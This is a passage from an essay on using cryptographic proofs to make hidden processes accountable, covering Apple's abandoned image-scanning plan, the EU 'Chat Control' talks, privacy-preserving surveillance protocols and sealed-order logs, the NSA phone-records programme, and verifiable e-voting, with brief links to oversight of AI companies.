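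Human review was the best defence against that kind of interference. If a foreign intelligence service had infiltrated two organizations and added the protest photo to both their lists, an Apple reviewer would see a crowd with banners instead of a child and wouldn't file a report, so the police wouldn't come. The intelligence service would gain nothing unless it also controlled the reviewers. The person flagged would still lose some privacy, because a stranger would have seen thirty of her pictures.

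However, the reviewers worked for Apple, so a government that could give Apple orders could also dictate what they reported. Apple promised to refuse any request to add other images to the list or to have reviewers report them. Abelson and colleagues expect companies to eventually comply with such demands from countries where they have substantial sales or employ staff. The system's technical design could reveal whether Apple had broken some of its promises, but it couldn't force Apple to keep them.

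A scanner like Apple's probably adds little danger in the most repressive states, as Green Dam shows, because a government that can order Apple to alter a list can presumably also order it to build a scanner. It probably adds more where courts limit what the state may demand. There, a company without a scanner can argue that building one would take years and make every phone less secure. If the scanner already exists, the government is asking only for a few more entries in a database, which a judge may find much easier to grant.

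### Why Apple gave up

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and dropped the plan in December 2022. In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, explained why in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted Apple to search iCloud for abuse images. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit. He also said searching for one kind of content could enable bulk surveillance and create demand for searches of encrypted messages.

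In 2021, when critics worried that Apple would expand the scanning, the company promised to refuse any demand to do so. Two years later, it treated the same worry as a reason not to build the system, without saying that the cryptography had failed.

Critics of the plan sometimes pass over the harm of abandoning it. Some people with large collections of abuse images on iCloud would go undetected, and the children in those pictures would have to live with the images continuing to circulate. That harm is no smaller if critics of the list are right that scanning could do other harm that would be difficult to detect or reverse.

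Apple kept another feature from the same announcement, software on a child's phone that warns children when they try to open or send a sexually explicit picture. It uses a classifier instead of a list, and nothing goes to Apple or the police. In the original plan, parents could choose to be alerted if a child under 13 went ahead, and Abelson and colleagues worried that such alerts might harm a gay teenager who hadn't told his family. That danger is real, but a government would gain much less from taking over a scanner that doesn't report to any authority.

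### Public proofs about a private list

Kulshrestha and Mayer later looked for a way to let the public check such a list without reading it. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) divide the criticism into distrust of the list and distrust of the software that uses it. They offer three kinds of proof and say their protocols are practical and would work with existing designs.

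One proof shows that named outside groups have approved the list. For example, a child-protection charity, a civil-liberties organization and a press-freedom group might each examine it under legal supervision and certify it. Users could then verify that their phones were using the certified list. Apple's audit would have checked whether the company had combined the submissions correctly. Groups with different loyalties could also check whether the entries belonged on the list. To add a protest photo secretly, an official would have to deceive or coerce every group whose approval the system required.

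Another proof shows that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is. The operator could prove that phones were not searching for the photograph of a man facing a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. This would let people check the specific images they expect a government to target. But it can't show that the list contains no political images, because a proof about fingerprints can't test whether an image is political. People also wouldn't think to ask about a leaked document they had never heard of. Someone must also decide which pictures qualify for a proof, since an abuser who could request unlimited proofs could find out which of his files wouldn't be detected.

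The remaining protocol ensures that users eventually learn about false matches. Under Apple's design, a person whose holiday photos were wrongly matched might never have known that a reviewer had looked at them. If users were notified, complaints could accumulate and journalists could investigate a pattern. The value of notification depends on who decides whether a match was false. If a state outlaws a picture and openly adds it to the list, the system doesn't treat a match with that picture as false.

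Scheffler and colleagues concede that technology alone cannot settle either kind of distrust. Their proofs make secret additions to the list much harder, which is a large gain over Apple's design. But they don't prevent a legislature from openly ordering an addition, or a government from replacing the groups that certify the list. The civil-liberties organization could then refuse to sign, and users would see that its signature was missing. Whether its refusal stopped the government would depend on the courts and the voters. Trask and colleagues' question, "ideal for whom?", applies to the choice of signatories as much as to the choice of images.

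### The European proposal

The European Union has spent more than four years arguing over whether to make companies search for this material. The European Commission proposed a regulation in May 2022, which opponents call "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, an independent court or authority could order a messaging service to scan its users' messages for up to 24 months, or up to 12 months if the scan was for grooming, in which an adult befriends a child in order to abuse them. The orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services, where the scan would have to run on users' phones.

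Both bodies that must agree on the law have moved away from this. The European Parliament adopted a position in 2023 that exempted encrypted services. In the Council, where the member states negotiate, the Danish presidency proposed in October 2025 to drop compulsory orders and make voluntary scanning permanent. Voluntary scanning was already allowed under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law, but the exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the Parliament refused to extend it. In July, 311 members voted against restoring it and 228 voted for it, but the Council restored it anyway, until April 2028. According to Mondaq, the way the Council did so could be challenged in court.

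On 2 December 2026 the permanent law was still unsettled, and negotiators hoped that the round scheduled for 8 December would be the last. The Council and the Commission want to keep voluntary scanning permanently. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, a report by the German news site Netzpolitik, the Parliament's negotiators insist that companies should search only individual users, only for known material and only with a judge's approval. That would be much closer to an ordinary search warrant than Apple's system was.

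Encryption is also in dispute again. The member states had agreed to let each provider choose whether to scan encrypted messages. A proposal by the Irish presidency, leaked on 1 December, would remove the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow scanning on phones before encryption, according to Netzpolitik's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. More than 600 researchers from 34 countries urged the negotiators to accept the Parliament's targeted approach, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that compiles its own list of abuse images, replied earlier in the year that limiting searches to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem.

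Europe has paid less attention to who writes the list. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, also from Netzpolitik, online services that search for known images still rely mainly on NCMEC's database, so an American organization decides most of what they look for. EU negotiators have agreed on parts of the role of a new EU Centre, which could search public parts of the internet for known and new material.

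Several governments also want companies to search private messages for new images and for grooming. A list of fingerprints can't find either, so the services would need classifiers. The researchers argue in their letter that nobody can yet build a reliable classifier with an error rate below a few per cent. At 2 per cent, a service carrying a billion innocent messages a day would wrongly flag 20 million of them. Classifiers would also be harder for the public to check. Scheffler and colleagues can prove that a given picture is absent from a list, but a classifier has no such list and may flag an image nobody has seen before.

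## Secret surveillance orders: proving that a hidden rule was followed

Citizens could also use these tools to check the state, which is hard because investigations often need secrecy. A suspect who learns that the police have asked for her emails will stop writing them, so judges seal many surveillance orders and forbid companies to mention them. The public then can't tell whether the police are following the rules, and with one American programme it didn't know what the rules were either.

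### One phone in 150,000

While hunting a gang called the High Country Bandits, the FBI obtained records of the phones that had been near three banks when the robbers struck. The records covered about 150,000 users, and only one phone appeared at all three places and times. Agents arrested its owner and could prove that he was one of the robbers, but they also had the phone numbers of everyone else in the records.

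*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) proposes a way to find the one phone without exposing the rest. A repository stores the records under encryption that needs keys from several government agencies. This encryption is randomized, so two records of the same number look different and nobody can match them. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a layer of a second kind, using a temporary key. Once all the agencies have done this, two records of the same number look identical but remain unreadable. The agencies pick out the values that appear in every set and jointly decrypt only those. If there are far more matches than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, which keeps the matches unreadable until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant.

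The second kind of encryption raises a phone number *m* to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a large public prime *p*. If three agencies hold the secret powers *a*, *b* and *c*, every record of *m* ends up as:

((*m*^*a*)^*b*)^*c* = *m*^(*abc*) (mod *p*)

The result is the same whichever agency goes first, so the records match. Unlike with an ordinary hash, an agency can't test guesses at the number without the other agencies' keys.

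The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 records. In *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) cut this to 10.5 minutes by handling many records at once on better hardware. Either is fast enough for a robbery investigation, which usually takes days. They also built a private version of contact chaining, in which investigators start from a suspect and look at whom she called, whom those people called, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps reach 30³ = 27,000 people, nearly all of them irrelevant. The system collected that many encrypted records in under two minutes, and the agencies could then check them for overlap with another set.

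Garfinkel's mass-screening protocol could hide its search criteria, but here it is public that the search is for phones that were at all of certain places. Segal and colleagues insist on this under their "openness principle", which lets an agency conceal the details of a case but requires public law to set out any procedure that uses private information about people who aren't under suspicion. The cryptography would work just as well without the principle, so a legislature has to impose it.

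Several agencies must cooperate to form a quorum, but all the key-holders belong to the same government. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford, two of the designers, answer their critics. One objection is that a "rubber-stamp" court could set the limit on matches so high that the agencies decrypt everything. Feigenbaum and Ford call this a reasonable point of view, but reply that it describes how surveillance works now and that citizens could demand something better, which leaves the quality of the safeguard up to voters.

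### A public log of sealed orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes an accountability system for the orders American judges use to make technology companies hand over customers' data. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Hardly anyone appeals, because the target doesn't know about the order, the company wants to save on legal costs, and an agency that loses would rather not risk an unfavorable precedent.

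The system uses a public log that participants can add to but never edit. When a judge signs an order, she posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company posts a commitment to the data it returns, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered. Anyone can check the proofs. Once the seal expires, people can ask the court to open its commitment, and MIT News notes that a refusal would become known.

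In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor faced charges of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, a forger would have had no judge's commitment to match and so couldn't have produced a valid proof.

The courts would also publish statistics without pooling their files. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 4. The first splits 7 into 12, −9 and 4, and the second splits 4 into −3, 20 and −13. Each judge sends one piece to each of three servers. Each server adds the two pieces it receives, and the results, 9, 11 and −9, sum to the correct total of 11. No server sees either judge's figure. (A real system uses random pieces and arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed number, so that a single piece reveals nothing.) Frankle and colleagues have the twelve regional appeals courts act as the servers, and the figures stay private as long as at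 least one of those courts is honest.

The researchers tested the system on a single computer with made-up data. It added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges, slightly more than the real number of federal judges, in under 20 seconds. Harder questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders to Google, took much longer to answer, and those tests stopped at about 250 judges. Each zero-knowledge proof was 287 bytes. Producing one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking it took well under a second. Computing time and storage are therefore unlikely to stop a court from using the system.

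The proofs they built are quite narrow. One shows that the email address in an agency's request is the same as the one in a judge's order. Another shows that the address appears in one of up to 1,000 recent orders, for cases where identifying the order would reveal too much. Neither shows that the judge had good grounds for signing.

Frankle and colleagues also acknowledge that no technology can force people to log what they actually do. If an agency logs one request and sends another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. If the agency and the company collude and log nothing, the system can't detect it. As a fallback, a judge can ask for the log entries when prosecutors use the data in court. Frankle and colleagues suggest extending the system to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees national security surveillance in secret, but they note that much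 of the data from this surveillance may never leave the intelligence agencies. In those cases, no trial judge would ask for the entries.

### The order that covered everyone

The design assumes that the rules are public. The NSA's collection of telephone records shows what happens when they aren't. Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the government to demand "tangible things" that were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. In May 2006 the surveillance court accepted that this covered the bulk collection of phone companies' call records. The digital-rights group EFF points out that even a careful reader couldn't have worked out from the text of the law that such a programme existed.

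Few people who knew about the surveillance programme could speak about it publicly. *The Laws You Can't See*, an article carried by the Benton Institute, describes how Senator Ron Wyden tried to draw attention to it while censoring himself, as the law required. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order that Snowden had leaked. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the order directed Verizon to hand over its call records every day.

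In May 2015 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit (2015) held that section 215 did not authorize the programme. The judges were unanimous, and their opinion called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). According to a passage quoted by the law firm Steptoe, the government conceded that most of the records contained nothing directly relevant. It argued that they counted anyway because the NSA might find something useful among them at some unknown future time. The court didn't rule on whether the programme was constitutional, and it didn't order the NSA to stop, since section 215 was due to expire within weeks.

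If the public log had been running since 2006, the surveillance court would have posted a commitment to its order. The NSA would have proved that its demand matched the order, and Verizon would have proved that it supplied only what the order covered. Since the order covered everything, both proofs would have been valid every day for years. The number of orders would have looked reassuringly small, because a single order could cover millions of people. A count of the people affected would have revealed the programme, but under the design the courts choose which statistics to publish.

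A zero-knowledge proof establishes a statement of this form:

there is a secret *w* for which *R*(*x*, *w*) is true

Here *x* is the public part (the commitments on the log), *w* is the secret part (the order and the request), and *R* is the rule, which somebody has written as a program. The proof can make it practically certain that the secret documents satisfy *R*, but it is no evidence that *R* is a correct reading of the law. The surveillance court and the appeals court disagreed about one word in a statute, and neither of the two proofs would have shown which court was right.

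Compliance proofs could still have exposed a different failure. In 2009 the surveillance court discovered that the government had repeatedly misdescribed how it used the records, and that the NSA had routinely searched them with terms that didn't meet the court's standard. If the NSA's computers had logged every search, the agency would have had to prove that each term was on an approved list, which it couldn't have done. The court might then have caught the violations years earlier. That would be a substantial benefit, especially since the court has said it can't independently check whether agencies obey it, as Frankle and colleagues report.

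*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a scheme that hides the rule as well as the records. An agency could prove to everyone that it had followed a secret law, but people wouldn't know what the law required unless it became public. The scheme prevents backdating, so if the law did become public, officials couldn't pretend that a different one had applied.

Proof that the government followed a secret rule is not enough, because people also need to know a law in order to challenge it. Dorf on Law's *Secret Law* (2013) considers the argument that citizens need to know only the laws they have to obey, and that since privacy laws bind the government, it is sufficient for the NSA to know what they mean. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) won its case in the Second Circuit by disputing the government's reading of the law, which it could do only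 because someone had leaked that reading.

### A court that heard one side

The Chief Justice chooses the surveillance court's members from among sitting federal judges. When they approved the bulk collection, they heard arguments only from the government's lawyers and depended on the agencies for most of their facts. A judge in that position can come to share the government's view without any bribe or threat, because nobody is there to point out its flaws. This is capture by deference, and an AI auditor who heard only from the company under audit would run the same risk. The court objected when it discovered the violations in 2009, but it was still renewing the programme in 2013.

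The court's approval also helped the programme survive a change of president. As a candidate, Barack Obama attacked George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping mainly because Bush had bypassed Congress and the courts. By the time Obama took office, the surveillance court had approved the NSA's programmes. That answered his main objection, and he continued them with little change. A public proof that the NSA was following the court's orders would probably have made the collection look even more legitimate.

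In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215. The records would stay with the phone companies, and the NSA could obtain those linked to a specific search term. The Act also let the court appoint an outside lawyer with a security clearance to argue against the government, and it required declassified versions of the court's significant opinions. These changes let somebody dispute the rule itself, and so addressed the problem that the proofs would have missed. But the court decides when to hear the outside lawyer, and in October 2016 the ACLU was still asking it to release important rulings from before the Act.

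Even a ruling that the surveillance was illegal may change little for the people it affected. In 2020 another federal appeals court found that the bulk collection had broken the law, but it upheld the convictions of four Somali men whose prosecution had involved the phone records.

### Why the NSA didn't search privately

In January 2014, Obama asked whether software could let intelligence agencies collect targeted information instead of collecting in bulk. The National Academy of Sciences reported that no software could fully replace bulk collection. Cryptography can't recover old records that a phone company has deleted, and encrypted searches need more computing power than ordinary ones.

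The first privacy official on Obama's National Security Council staff later accepted that conclusion but thought it sent the wrong message. Once the records stayed with the phone companies, the NSA could have searched them by multiparty computation, without showing the companies its targets or seeing records it didn't need. The government had funded much of the research behind such tools. The former official thought they went unused mostly because lawmakers and senior officials didn't know what the tools could do or what to ask. American law let agencies use large databases without technical safeguards, so they had little reason to find out.

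Ignorance probably doesn't explain everything, because an agency that is legally allowed to hold readable records loses flexibility by encrypting them. Feigenbaum and Ford had heard the objection that agencies would pay for an encrypted database only if it supported every kind of search they might later want. They suggest starting with intersections, which agencies already use routinely.

Feigenbaum and Ford also take seriously the risk that a private way of searching phone records could do harm. Engineers may one day be able to build phone networks that generate fewer records about who called whom. Agencies that rely on those records would resist the change, and being able to search them privately would strengthen the agencies' case for keeping the old networks. Feigenbaum and Ford would accept that risk if governments agreed to conduct surveillance under public rules, with tools that outside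 experts can inspect.

Private searches would also make the public log less reliable, because a company can't report a mismatch between the log and a request that is hidden from it. Engineers might solve this problem by requiring a proof that each hidden search matches a judge's order. The judge could then be the only person outside the agency who knew what the agency was searching for.

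## Electronic voting: oversight that citizens cannot check themselves

In most of the designs described so far, a few specialists check the proofs and everybody else takes their word for it. By contrast, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that when a state uses electronic voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the election reliably and without special expertise.

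### Two million votes inside machines

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys to make their choices, which the machine stored on a memory module. When voting ended, the machine displayed and printed the totals, but it kept no paper record of individual votes. A national technical institute had tested sample machines, but the Interior Ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

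Two people challenged the election. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that in tests on a similar Dutch model, someone with brief training could swap a storage chip in under five minutes. The ministry replied that no election is completely secure, and that an attacker would need to know how each local authority stored its machines. It also thought that letting anyone verify an election down to the last technical detail would go too far.

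The judges argued from the purpose of elections and left open how secure the machines were. Voters hand power to parliament, and every other office of state draws its authority from that act. People can have well-founded trust in the result only if they can check for themselves that the transfer of power was lawful. The state's duty to run elections properly is no substitute for that check. Computers make the problem more serious because one faulty or altered program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas rigging a paper election takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

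A voter using a Nedap machine could see that it had registered a ballot, but not what it had recorded. Officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but these numbers would match even if the machine had moved a thousand votes from one party to another. In a recount, the machine would only read its own memory again.

The ministry pointed to official testing, secure storage and criminal penalties. The judges answered that these could not make up for citizens being unable to check for themselves. They said the same about publishing test reports or even source code, because only specialists can evaluate them and the testing happens long before anyone votes.

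The judges did allow exceptions, such as postal voting. Nobody watches a postal voter fill in her ballot, but postal voting lets more people take part, which is also a constitutional aim. The judges found no comparable reason for exempting voting machines. Secrecy did not justify an exemption, because it protects only the moment of choosing and doesn't prevent the public from watching what follows. Neither did speed, since officials counting paper ballots usually have a preliminary national result within hours.

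The remedy was narrow. The court struck down the ministry's regulation on voting machines because it didn't require machines that citizens could check, but upheld the statute that permits voting machines. It also ruled that using the Nedap models had been unconstitutional, even though there was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with one. Because there was no such sign, it let the election result stand.

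The judges also described machines that would be acceptable, such as one that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check before she casts it. Officials could then recount the paper by hand. The judges left open whether some other technology could meet the standard.

### Ballots that voters can trace

Cryptographers have proposed a solution called end-to-end verifiable voting. It aims to let each voter check that the system recorded her ballot, and to let anyone check the count, without revealing how anybody voted. The system can't give her a receipt that shows her choice, because a vote-buyer or a bullying husband could demand to see it.

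In a typical design, such as the open-source system Helios, the voter's device encrypts her choice and shows her a tracking code, which is a hash of the encrypted ballot. She can either cast that ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the device must reveal how it encrypted the ballot, so she can use separate software to check that it contained her choice. She then discards that ballot and starts again. The device has to produce the code before she enters her decision to cast or challenge, so it can't alter only the ballots that go unchallenged.

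A few voters who test their ballots can protect everybody else. If a corrupt program tries to alter 1,000 ballots and each voter has a 1 in 50 chance of testing hers, the probability that nobody catches it is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, about 2 in a billion. But if the program alters only 100 ballots, the probability rises to about 13 per cent, and 100 votes can decide a village election. A voter who catches the program may also have trouble convincing anybody. She knows that she chose the Greens and the device encrypted a vote for the Liberals, but an official can say she pressed the wrong button.

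Once she casts her ballot, it appears in encrypted form on a public list, where she can look for her code. Helios can then add up the votes without decrypting any of them individually. Suppose a vote *m* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The system encrypts it using a random number *r* and two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and the important part of the result is *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*. Multiplying two such ballots together gives:

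(*g*^*m*₁ × *h*^*r*₁) × (*g*^*m*₂ × *h*^*r*₂) = *g*^(*m*₁+*m*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁+*r*₂)

Multiplying two encrypted votes gives an encryption of their sum. Anyone can multiply all the ballots on the list, and trustees who share the decryption key then decrypt only the total. Each ballot comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it contains a 0 or a 1, so nobody can cast a vote worth 500. The trustees also publish a proof that they decrypted the total correctly.

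In other systems, a series of servers shuffles the encrypted votes and re-encrypts each one so that it looks different, which breaks the link between voters and ballots. Each server must prove that it did only this and didn't replace any votes. The trustees can then decrypt the ballots one by one.

This is a huge improvement on the Nedap machines. A voter can find her code on the list, and a newspaper or a losing party can check the arithmetic on its own computers. But most people could only look up the code unaided. To know that the code stands for her choice, or that the servers shuffled the votes correctly, a voter has to rely on software and on people who understand it. The German judges said that voters must not have to rely on the system's technical integrity alone. A system would probably fail their test if its only evidence for a result were a proof that specialists could read. It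 would have a much better chance of passing if it also kept paper ballots that volunteers could recount.

### A false result with a valid proof

Switzerland's experience shows how much depends on the specialists. Swiss Post, the national postal service, offered an internet voting system built by the company Scytl. Its servers shuffled the encrypted votes and generated proofs that they had done so correctly. Swiss rules required a public review of systems used above a certain scale, and Swiss Post released the code for analysis in 2019.

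Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, reported that a dishonest insider who held certain secret values could replace ballots and still produce a proof of correct shuffling that passed every check. The attacks they described needed some further conditions, such as voters' devices being compromised or the election being set up in a particular way. But if an insider had carried one out, no change to the audit would have revealed it afterwards.

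Scytl had commissioned or written a formal mathematical proof that the system was secure, which should have been a strong safeguard. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained a mistake, but it falsely assumed that the shuffle was sound. They thought the flaw looked like an honest error by people who didn't fully understand a difficult protocol, but noted that a clever saboteur would choose a flaw that looked accidental.

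According to Open Privacy's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, Scytl confirmed the problems, and because of them, officials in the Australian state of New South Wales had to install an emergency patch during an election. Swiss Post suspended its system. In June the Swiss government cited the disclosures when it delayed plans to make e-voting a regular option.

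### Votes that nobody could open

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had a different problem in 2025, when its election produced no result. Seven posts were up for election, according to the IACR (2025), and its members, who include many of the world's leading cryptographers, voted using Helios. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the association had to discard the election and hold another.

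All three trustees had to take part so that no two could secretly decrypt votes. Heise's *WTF* observed that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. They decided to require only two of the three trustees in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), and Yung resigned as a trustee.

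A simple calculation shows what they gained and gave up. Suppose each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing a key, independently of the others. If the count needs all three keys, it fails with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. If it needs only two, it fails when at least two trustees lose theirs:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

That is about fifty times safer. But if each trustee also has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt, the probability that enough are corrupt to read the votes rises about 150-fold, from 0.02³, or 8 in a million, to the same 0.12 per cent. Designers of AI chips that need several signatures face the same choice. In an election, at least, the damage from collusion is limited. Two corrupt trustees could find out how people voted, but they couldn't announce a false total, because they would have to publish a valid proof of it.

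Requiring every trustee to agree also gives each one a veto. Nobody has suggested that Yung lost his key on purpose. But in a bitter political election, a trustee who expected his side to lose could pretend to have lost his key, and outsiders might never know whether he was careless or dishonest.

A few months later, on 8 March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt was similarly unable to decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum, because every USB stick holding the necessary code failed. The votes came from citizens living abroad and people with disabilities. SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* (2026) quoted the head of the cantonal government as saying that their political rights had presumably been violated. Prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected electoral fraud, and the canton suspended e-voting until the end of the year. The canton had planned to extend e-voting to 30 per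 cent of its voters that summer.

According to Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026), the margins were too wide for the missing votes to have changed the outcome. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) reproduces a statement in which federal officials said that the e-voting system and the encrypted votes were unaffected. That may be true of the software, but it would be little comfort to the people whose votes nobody counted. If an official loses the key to a metal ballot box, somebody can cut off the lock in front of witnesses. Well-encrypted votes can't be opened without the key, so carelessness with a memory stick can disenfranchise people as effectively as fraud.

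Basel also complicates the German judges' position. A postal ballot may not reach a citizen living in Australia in time, so without e-voting she might not be able to vote. The judges excused postal voting from full public scrutiny because it helped more people to vote. A government could make the same argument for a small internet vote among citizens abroad, though the argument weakens as the vote includes more people who could easily use paper.

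### Bridges, medicines and ballots

Defenders of verifiable voting reasonably argue that not everybody needs to be able to check the software. Hardly anyone can work out whether a bridge will hold or a medicine is safe, but people use both because they trust engineers and regulators, and they could trust voting software in the same way. If the code is open, people don't even have to trust the government's own experts, since rival experts can look for mistakes. The Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt, the canton's government, gave this reason for publishing the system's code and documentation, which let qualified people run and analyse the system themselves.

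The Swiss flaw is good evidence for the reply. Once outsiders had the code, Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni each found the same problem independently of Lewis and colleagues. If the code had stayed secret, as Nedap's did, the flaw might still be there.

However, the official arrangements for outside review deserve only part of the credit, because Lewis and colleagues checked the code on their own terms. They never enrolled in Swiss Post's official test. They took the code from an unofficial copy and asked researchers with official access to confirm that it was genuine. In slides for a talk later that year, Lewis (2019) said they had decided not to sign any non-disclosure agreements and had contacted Swiss Post only as a courtesy. Lewis and colleagues also warned that they had examined only one critical part of a highly complex system and couldn't rule out serious flaws elsewhere.

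A deeper weakness of the comparison with bridges is that a false election result can look exactly like a true one. When a bridge falls down, everyone can see that the engineers were wrong, and doctors can detect a dangerous medicine, though less easily, by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't. Engineers also seldom gain anything from a collapsed bridge, while the people who benefit from a false election result may then control the police, the budget and the appointment of experts. An election has to convince the losers, who have good reason to suspect experts chosen by the winners.

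Most voters in paper elections also rely on other people, leaving the count to volunteers and party observers. But anyone who doubts the count can go and watch the next one, and will understand what she sees. She would need years of training to check a shuffle proof. The German rule keeps it easy to become a checker, which matters even if few people do.

The German standard may still be too strict for the oversight of AI companies. The judges were strict about elections because elections are how citizens control everyone else. Voters who can dismiss a government can let it appoint experts to inspect reactors, aircraft and perhaps AI models, and replace the government if the experts prove useless. This argument is strong if failures come to light while there is still time to correct them. It is weaker for a system whose failures stay hidden, as the surveillance court's approval of bulk collection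 did, or for one that could help a government avoid ever losing power.

Ordinary people can also check less of a proof about an AI model than of a voting proof. A voter has a ballot and a code, and can complain if the code is missing from the list. Thousands of voters each hold a small piece of evidence, which the losing party has a strong incentive to collect. If a company proves that its model refused 99 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon, citizens have nothing of their own to look up in that proof. There are exceptions, such as a novelist who wants proof that her books were not in the training data. But for most claims about what a model can or will do, citizens would have to rely entirely on other people's checks.

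### What people make of the guarantees

Better explanations might help. In *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation*, Agrawal, Binns and colleagues (2021) interviewed a deliberately varied group of people who build and deploy tools such as multiparty computation and differential privacy, including cryptographers, software developers, senior managers, policymakers and designers. The interviews revealed three difficulties: turning a vague idea like privacy into something a computer can calculate, making the tools usable for developers who aren't cryptographers, and explaining the tools and making them accountable to the public.

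The third difficulty is the most relevant here. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the people whose data goes into these systems are often not users in the normal sense. They may be taxpayers, loan applicants or suspected terrorists, and may not know that the system exists. Even if they did, they might be unable to tell whether it protected their privacy.

Agrawal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Bullek and colleagues had members of the public try the coin-toss technique for answering embarrassing questions and choose how much noise to add to a particularly sensitive answer. Most chose the most private setting, but 20 per cent chose the least private one, and some said that adding more noise felt like lying. These people understood that the method would sometimes give a false answer on their behalf, but they didn't see it as protection.

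Xiong and colleagues tested several explanations of differential privacy, including ones that technology companies and the US Census Bureau had used. People found explanations easier to understand when they spelled out the implications, and these also made them more willing to share their data. In 2021, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles reported from surveys with 2,424 respondents that the descriptions of differential privacy in use shaped people's expectations haphazardly and could mislead them about what a particular system protected.

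In another study, Qin and colleagues found that analogies made people more confident in a scheme that splits data into secret shares, but confidence doesn't enable people to check the scheme. A good analogy for shuffling, such as shaking a sealed box of envelopes, would have made the Swiss system sound just as trustworthy before Lewis and colleagues found the flaw as after engineers fixed it. An honest explanation would have to include who tested the system, what they were allowed to see and who paid them.

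### Rivals who can check, and citizens who can decide

If most people will always have to rely on experts, a government could at least fund independent ones, for example by giving each party in parliament money to hire its own team, much as parties send observers to a paper count. The Swiss episode suggests that these teams would need the complete code, enough time to examine it, and the right to publish their findings without asking permission. They would also need a way to confirm that the voting system is running the published code.

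Rival teams would be new overseers, so the recursive oversight problem returns, but in a milder form. Nobody has to trust a team that can demonstrate the flaw it found. Lewis and colleagues published examples of false proofs and encouraged people to run the checks on them. Creating those examples took expertise, but seeing that they passed when they should have failed took much less. One honest team can therefore expose a broken system even if all the others have been captured. If a team finds nothing, however, people must judge for themselves whether it looked hard enough.

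The teams could say whether a proof works, but they would have no special authority to decide what it should prove or whether officials should use the system at all. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a 2024 paper on the democratic control of AI, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that experts and interest groups now settle too many such questions among themselves, in standards bodies and professional communities. He proposes citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate, and a separate "control" branch of government to supervise how the state uses AI. The idea of a control branch comes from the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen.

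He recognizes that experts can capture an assembly too, much as hearing only one side swayed the American surveillance court, so he wants competing experts. He also notes that most people can't understand the technical information governments disclose, so they need independent organizations to analyze it. Publicly funded rival teams could both advise the assembly and analyze disclosures for the public.

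Assemblies are expensive, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that there can't be one for each of the thousands of algorithms in use. They would have to focus on the most important questions, such as whether a cryptographic proof is enough evidence for a particular use of power. An assembly might decide, as the German judges did, that people need something they can inspect themselves. Elections can provide that fairly cheaply, since volunteers can count paper ballots in an evening. Nobody has an equivalent of the paper ballot for a large AI model, so an assembly that insisted on one would in practice be asking companies not to use the model for that purpose.

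## Outside audits of platforms: who approves the questions

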